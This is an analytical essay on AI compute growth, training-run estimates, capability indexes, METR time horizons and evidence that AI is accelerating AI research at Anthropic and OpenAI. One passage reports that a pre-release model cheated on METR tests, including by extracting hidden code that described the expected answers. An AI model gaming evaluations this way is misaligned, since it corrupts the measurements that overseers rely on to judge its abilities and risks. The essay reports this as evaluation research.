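For more recent systems, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual data centers from satellite images and permits. By its count, the record for computing power at one site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for electrical power has grown 2.3× a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an improvement of about 1.4× a year in computing power per watt, which agrees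 with Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year.

In November 2026 the largest known site by computing power was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second in power capacity, with 946 MW, behind the 1,037 MW of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which the AI company Anthropic uses. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

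Colossus 2 is almost exactly on trend, a little over a month ahead of Epoch AI's fitted line. That line starts at 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, doubles every seven months, and reaches about 1.3 million by November 2026. This growth of 3.3× a year is faster than the 2.5× a year for AI supercomputers up to 2025, but it is weak evidence of acceleration because the newer series covers only about two years and follows a single record holder at a time.

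### Private clusters, estimated sales and peak speeds

All of these series leave out a great deal. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the computing power of all AI supercomputers. It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and it covers government systems better than company ones because governments disclose more. Low coverage does not bias a growth rate if the missing share stays the same. But if coverage of total computing power had fallen from 20% to 10% over six years, measured growth would be too low by about 12% a year. The trend for leading systems could also change if a few very large private clusters have gone unreported.

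The sales figures are estimates too, because chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. The price-performance series omits several designs, including Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, so the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

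Chips may not start running until months after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that, of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably owned or used less than half of the operational total, so growth in the world's stock of chips is a poor guide to how much computing power any one developer can use to train a model.

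H100-equivalents count only peak arithmetic speed, but the speed of running a trained model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI has built an index that includes both. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Operations per second therefore understate how quickly the hardware has improved, at least for this use.

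## Measured growth in the compute used to train AI

Training compute is the clearest candidate for a lasting change in growth rate. In the half-century before 2010, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Since then it has doubled about every six months, mostly because developers bought more chips and ran them for longer. Growth since 2025 is harder to judge because AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their largest models, and they now use much of their computing power for work that isn't included in counts of training operations.

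### How well outsiders can estimate a training run

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also known as *AI and Compute*, estimated AlexNet's training compute by both of the usual methods, counting operations and calculating from the chips used and their running time.

AlexNet's developers wrote that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, and OpenAI assumed that the program used a third of it. Five and a half days is 475,200 seconds, so the total is

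2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

To count the operations, OpenAI started from the data. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Running one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, so each pair counts as two operations. Training takes about three times as much work as running the network, because the program also has to calculate how to adjust every parameter. That gives

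1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI's own total for the second method is slightly lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The same factor of 2 × 3 explains why a typical language model needs six operations per parameter for each piece of text. The close match for AlexNet was partly luck, since the one-third utilization was a guess. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones.

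The training compute of some recent models is just as easy to estimate. Meta's openly published Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At six operations per parameter for each piece of text, that implies training on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text.

Training compute is harder to estimate for closed models. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose scores and training compute are both known, then finds the amount of compute that matches the closed model's scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Estimates can also change a lot. Epoch AI once listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its table of notable models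 lists 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much.

Errors of this size matter much less over long periods than over short ones. If the last estimate in a series is three times too high, measured growth will be too high by about 12% a year over ten years, but by 73% a year over two years. The trend since 2010 is therefore much more reliable than any claim about growth in the past year.

### The break around 2010

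OpenAI originally analyzed only the years after AlexNet. When it added systems going back to 1959, it found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. The booms and busts in AI funding before 2012 seem to have had little effect on the trend.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the measurement with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They chose systems that were highly cited, historically important or otherwise notable. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months (95% confidence interval 17 to 29 months). From 2010 on, excluding a group of unusually large models, it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9 months). Annual growth rose from about 1.5× to 4.3×.

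Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as the date of the break based on the history of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, rather than by fitting lines to the data. Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips by 2006. By 2010, deep networks had set records in reading handwritten digits, and speech researchers were beginning to adopt them. People often date the rise of deep learning later, to AlexNet in 2012.

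The result hardly depends on the new era's starting date, which is a judgment call. Starting the era in 2012 instead changes the doubling time for all the later models from 5.6 months to 5.7, and the earlier doubling time from 21.3 months to 19.6. Sevilla and colleagues also saw no sudden jump in compute between the two eras, so the break is a change in the growth rate.

Since growth sped up around 2010, training compute has risen far above its earlier trend. Before then, the record doubled about every 20 months, reaching roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At that rate it would have reached about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a level the old trend would have needed around 50 more years to reach. The gap built up over 15 years of faster growth rather than through any single system.

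The older trend is based on only 19 systems over 58 years, but the two growth rates are so far apart that a few bad estimates could not explain the difference. It is less certain that growth changed abruptly. Epoch AI notes that it may instead have sped up smoothly, in which case two straight lines would only approximate it.

### AlphaGo and the 3.4-month doubling time

At OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, training compute grows more than 10× a year. The largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. If chips had improved by 1.5× a year and developers had paid for the rest of the growth, the hardware cost of the largest run would have risen from $5 million in 2018 to the world's entire annual hardware spending by about 2024.

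Sevilla and colleagues explain the high rate partly by a new group of very large models. The first was AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind introduced in late 2015. These models used around 100 times as much compute as expected from the main trend. At 4.3× a year, that equals a little over three years of growth, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. Compute for the large models then grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. A single line drawn through both groups from 2012 to 2017 would show very fast growth because the new group appeared near the end of that period.

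Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident that these models formed a separate group. They first picked the models out by eye, then set a numerical threshold to match.

One system, the 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero, had a particularly large effect on measured growth. OpenAI found that training it took roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, less than a two-hundredth as much. The difference probably depends on whether the total includes the compute used for the millions of moves the program made while playing against itself to produce training data. With the higher figure, growth appears to surge until 2017 and then stall. Alex Lyzhov found in 2021 that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was almost three years older. With the lower figure, GPT-3 needed nearly 500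 times as much.

Growth was unusually fast in those years even without AlphaGo Zero. Google's 2016 translation system used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier. The field could not sustain that growth of about 11× a year.

### Growth rates since 2010

Measured growth since 2010 depends on which models researchers include.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Source |
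|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Well-known, compute-intensive systems | 2012–2017 | over 10× | OpenAI |
| Notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.4× | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest models at each date | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest models at each date | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | Epoch AI |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | Epoch AI |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |

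The 4.4× figure is Epoch AI's headline, but the regression results on the same page give 4.7×, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's headline figure is 5×, with an interval of 4× to 6×. These intervals overlap and the figures cover different sets of models, so the difference between 4.4× and 5× is not evidence that growth has accelerated since 2020.

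The 9.5× rate for language models mostly reflects a late start. The original Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, took only 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 42,000 times as much three years later. By then language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, and their growth then slowed to about 5× a year.

Epoch AI also tested whether growth changed again after 2010, using 333 estimates for models released up to May 2024. It compared steady exponential growth with a change in slope, a sudden step, and growth that keeps accelerating. For notable models, none of these alternatives was clearly better than a steady exponential, though Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration.

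For the ten largest models at each date, a trend with a slowdown around 2018 fit much better than one without a break. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were tiny compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could expand them quickly by using more of the chips they had. Growth may then have slowed because experiments beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large, purpose-built clusters. Both the date and the size of the slowdown depend on how Epoch AI treats AlphaGo.

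One can check the recent trend by projecting growth of 4× or 5× a year from GPT-3's training compute and comparing the result with later models. Epoch AI did this for models up to 2023, and its later estimates can extend the comparison to 2025.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | At 4× a year from GPT-3 | At 5× a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – | – |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |
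| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

Every model after PaLM falls between the two lines. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the training compute record grew about 4.2× a year, somewhat below the headline figure of 5×. That figure comes from a line through the five largest language models at each date, so it need not match the growth between two record holders.

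### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute into three factors. It used 63 models released from 2018 on, each among the ten largest when it came out. Training compute for these models grew 4.2× a year, so the split does not apply exactly to the trend of 5× a year.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% |
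| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

Multiplying the three rates gives only about 3.6×, because Epoch AI did not have all three numbers for every model. Utilization may also have improved by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

The speed of the chips grew 1.41× a year, the same rate as Moore's law. Without more chips and longer runs, training compute would have stayed close to its pre-2010 trend.

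Training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4× longer each year over that period. If chip speed has continued to improve by 1.41× a year, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.5× a year. By this rough calculation, more chips account for nearly 60% of the growth, while longer runs and faster chips contribute about 20% each. Run length will probably contribute less in future, because very long runs eventually stop making economic sense.

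Cost data also suggest that spending is the main cause of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. Dividing the 5× annual growth in compute by 3.5 shows that the training compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.4× a year, close to the improvement in chip price-performance. On this estimate, spending accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth.

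*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth in costs, at 2.4× a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0× to 3.1×). It spread the price of the chips over their working life instead of charging it all to one model. Even at that rate, higher spending would explain a little over half of the growth in training compute. The change in growth rate is therefore real, but it came mainly from developers' willingness to spend more.

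### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

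Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Post-training then adapts it to particular tasks, often through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make its attempts at problems more likely to succeed. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

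Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to use post-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten with no loss of performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get equally good results with only $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. The exact reduction is uncertain because the data are limited and the results vary from test to test.

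Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Larger models take more time and compute to post-train, good training problems were scarce, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors to release something soon. With a smaller model, OpenAI could do more post-training in the time available.

Total training compute can hide this change. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training. If post-training grows tenfold every four months, one estimate cited by Epoch AI, it will reach 100 units after eight months, but the total will only have doubled, from 101 to 200. At 5× a year, the total would have grown almost threefold. Another tenfold increase in post-training over the next four months would raise the total more than fivefold, to 1,100 units.

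Epoch AI therefore expected the slowdown to be temporary. Once post-training took up a large share of total training compute, expanding it further would add substantially to that total, and bigger models would again require much more compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The most capable models had already fallen behind the trend in training compute before GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4 had, while the trend of 5× a year would have reached about 56 times as much by the end of that period. The compute record kept rising because a few developers trained much larger models, but those models were not always the most capable, so growth in the largest training runs is a poor guide to the compute used by the best models.

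### Compute outside the final training run

Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run. They leave out failed attempts, small tests of new ideas and the trial runs that developers use to choose settings. This work can require more compute than the final run. Epoch AI reports, based on media accounts, that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or running its products.

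OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run, but it may well have used more to develop the model. Its projected spending on research computing, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending covers experiments and running models as well as training.

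Running models is also taking more compute. A reasoning model performs extra computation every time it answers, so its developer can improve its answers without a larger training run. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for text from AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The extra computation also makes training compute harder to estimate. It can raise a reasoning model's test scores, so Epoch AI does not use those scores to estimate the model's training compute.

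Even what counts as part of a training run is unclear. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. If the smaller model's compute total includes only its own training, the total may look very small, although the model could not exist without the larger one. The conflicting figures for AlphaGo Zero show how much a choice like this can change the total.

Measuring each company's total compute use would avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) introduced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models. These estimates are too new to replace the long record of training runs.

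### The largest known runs

As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Outsiders' informal guesses for the closed frontier models of 2026 go above 10²⁷ FLOP, but they cannot confirm or refute Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6. If the record had kept growing by 4× to 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, six to nine times the figure for Grok 4.

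Hardware for a run of that size probably existed. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so a site with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, such as Colossus 2, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 40% utilization. But a company could divide the same chips among experiments, reinforcement learning and paying customers. The 5× trend is well supported up to mid-2025 but is an extrapolation for 2026.

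## Test results: whether AI capability has left its trend

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, but the models' test results have not improved at a steady pace. On the broadest index of AI capability, progress became about twice as fast during 2024 and has kept roughly that pace since. The cause of this acceleration is less clear, and researchers disagree about whether AI companies have sped up progress again by using their own models to do research.

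### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master each benchmark and that scores on its harder replacement are not comparable, so no single benchmark gives a long trend line. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score for each model. Like IQ, it uses results on many tests to estimate ability, which can't be measured directly.

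Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the statistics for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software searches for the values that best fit all the recorded answers. Two models can get comparable scores even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took both. To match the scale of the ECI, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

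The same formula explains why scores on single benchmarks often seem to jump. Suppose a benchmark's questions are all equally hard, with a = 1, and the ability of the best model rises by two units every quarter. If the best model starts four units below the questions' difficulty, it answers 2% of them correctly, and the best score over the next four quarters is 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score rises from 12% to 88% in half a year, although ability grows at a constant rate. A combined index, which converts scores back into ability, would show a straight line. A jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a break unless the index jumps too, or the benchmark tests something the index leaves out.

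*General capability*, a forum essay on measuring AI, points out that the spacing of ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130. So when the index starts rising twice as fast, the usefulness of models isn't necessarily growing twice as fast.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a date when growth in the best ECI score changed. It found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which it reports as a 90% acceleration. It also found that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning models.

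The earlier rates, 8 and 6, probably differ because the first analysis goes back to December 2021 and includes the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the non-reasoning series starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The dates can differ even if the underlying change was the same. The line through the reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and the line through the other models rises 6. In September 2024 the reasoning line is about five points higher, so the two lines cross about seven months earlier. The usual method for finding a bend fits one continuous line, so it would place the bend near that crossing, months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

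But Epoch AI's scores also suggest that ordinary models had started improving faster before o1. The next table gives the growth between pairs of record holders.

| From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 11.3 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 14.9 |

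The models in the first two rows improved by an average of 6 points a year, but scores barely rose in the first year and rose quickly in the next. The slow year may partly reflect an error in GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. If the slow year is real, reasoning models cannot fully explain the speed-up, because none of the models in these rows is a reasoning model.

There was also a small jump when o1-mini scored 136.6, up from the previous record of 130. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months, but it took less than three. This put o1-mini about ten months ahead of trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The steeper slope has mattered much more. Between September 2024 and June 2026 the record rose by about 26 points, whereas the old rate would have added about 10.

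The last two rows show no further acceleration in released models. OpenAI's own version of the index, which it uses to track frontier models, has risen slightly faster, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### Testing for a break

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted results that were not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also left out points or short stretches of the record to check whether a different curve would then predict best.

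Epoch AI applied this test to four measures. For three of them, the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the best fit was a pair of straight lines rather than a single one. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well. The data support a change in growth rate in 2024 much more strongly than any particular rate since then.

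The fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to grade.

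### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a more natural unit than the ECI. METR first finds out how long skilled people take on each task in a large set. In the original study, these ranged from single steps lasting a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then tests an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model takes.

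The time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and that its estimate of recent growth was much higher than before.

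| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original trend, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 table, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8× |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

The lower three rows are based on different models and tasks, so they are not evidence that growth slowed after January and then recovered. All three show much faster growth than the original trend.

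The time horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Horizons would then double every 7.5 months at 8 ECI points a year and every 4.3 months at 14. This agreement is some evidence that the change of pace is not just a product of the ECI's scale, but the two measures are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on programming.

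METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable because its older suite has very few tasks that long, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's range was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. By April 2026 the record was roughly 17 hours, according to the website Globaia.

Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

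METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months.

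Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend in time horizons has therefore continued mainly for work whose results a computer can check.

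### Reasoning training and algorithmic efficiency

Because training compute did not start growing faster in 2024, something else must have made capability accelerate. Within a few months of one another, developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes.

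If reinforcement learning was the main cause of the faster pace, that pace might not last. Developers could expand reinforcement learning so quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

Better algorithms could also speed up progress without faster growth in compute. A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3× a year, so developers need about a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. Other estimates are far higher, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that published rates differ by a factor of ten. Large one-time improvements make the rate harder to estimate. If the methods behind reasoning models cut pre-training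 compute tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates, that alone equaled about two years of progress at 3× a year.

To explain a doubling in the pace of capability growth, efficiency would have to improve 45× a year, rather than the usual estimate of 3×. This assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of compute multiplied by efficiency. With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, the product grows 15× a year. Doubling the pace on a logarithmic scale means squaring that factor, to 225×. If compute still grows 5× a year, efficiency has to account for the remaining 45×. Either the usual estimate misses most of the recent improvement in efficiency, or training on problems with checkable answers has raised test scores faster than the assumed relationship would predict.

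### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest claim of a second acceleration concerns Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

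METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast. It said that a true figure of 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic published lower estimates of at least 1.5× in the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7× in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

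Outsiders cannot test those models. They also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that details of what caused the speedup would help other developers go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports disagreement within METR's team.

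METR cautioned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that much of the public improvement came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. The steady ECI trend across all companies is consistent with this, although it would not yet reflect unreleased models. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can be true even if training compute did not grow faster, because companies can also spend more on staff, experiments and running models.

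Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that their best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive as normal, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, among other problems. METR also had reason for doubt from a 2025 trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers thought that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is better evidence about self-reports than about current AI.

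Records of work done avoid that bias but are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output may not double a company's rate of progress, because experiments still take time and computing power.

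### Tests and everyday research work

OpenAI has published monthly data on how often its agents complete real research tasks. The top two rows of the next table give its figures. The bottom two rows apply METR's method very roughly, by drawing a success curve through just those two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
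| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. It is far below the working week that METR's newest tests suggest. The 80% horizon, the length they complete four times in five, barely grew. By this estimate, agents became much better at long tasks that they still fail more often than not, but hardly more reliable at short ones.

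That pattern helps explain Naam's conclusion that real-world progress is much slower than the famous charts suggest. At an 80% success rate, he estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those benchmarks would predict. This is good evidence against using METR's horizons to judge how long a job a company can safely give an agent. It is weaker evidence against rapid growth, because the result depends on the success rate required.

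The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but 25% of attempts to write code for systems that run models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have assigned different tasks as the models improved. Its researchers say people still came up with most of the main ideas behind its latest models.

### Whether the speedup could sustain itself

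AI that helps with research could cause more than a single rise in the growth rate. Better models could speed up research, which would produce still better models, and so on. Tadepalli asks when such a loop would keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. In his model, the level of AI technology, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β),

where R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

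AI has to improve fast enough in both efficiency, the amount of research work it can do with a given amount of compute, and capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Without better capability, the tasks that only people can do slow down the research as a whole. As AI takes on more tasks, it also needs better efficiency, because the same chips have to cover all of them.

The conditions are

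λη/β > 1 for efficiency, and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1 for capability.

A 1% improvement in technology raises AI's research work per unit of compute by η% and cuts by μ% the share of tasks that only people can do. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. If the ratio is above one, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces more than enough to achieve the next doubling.

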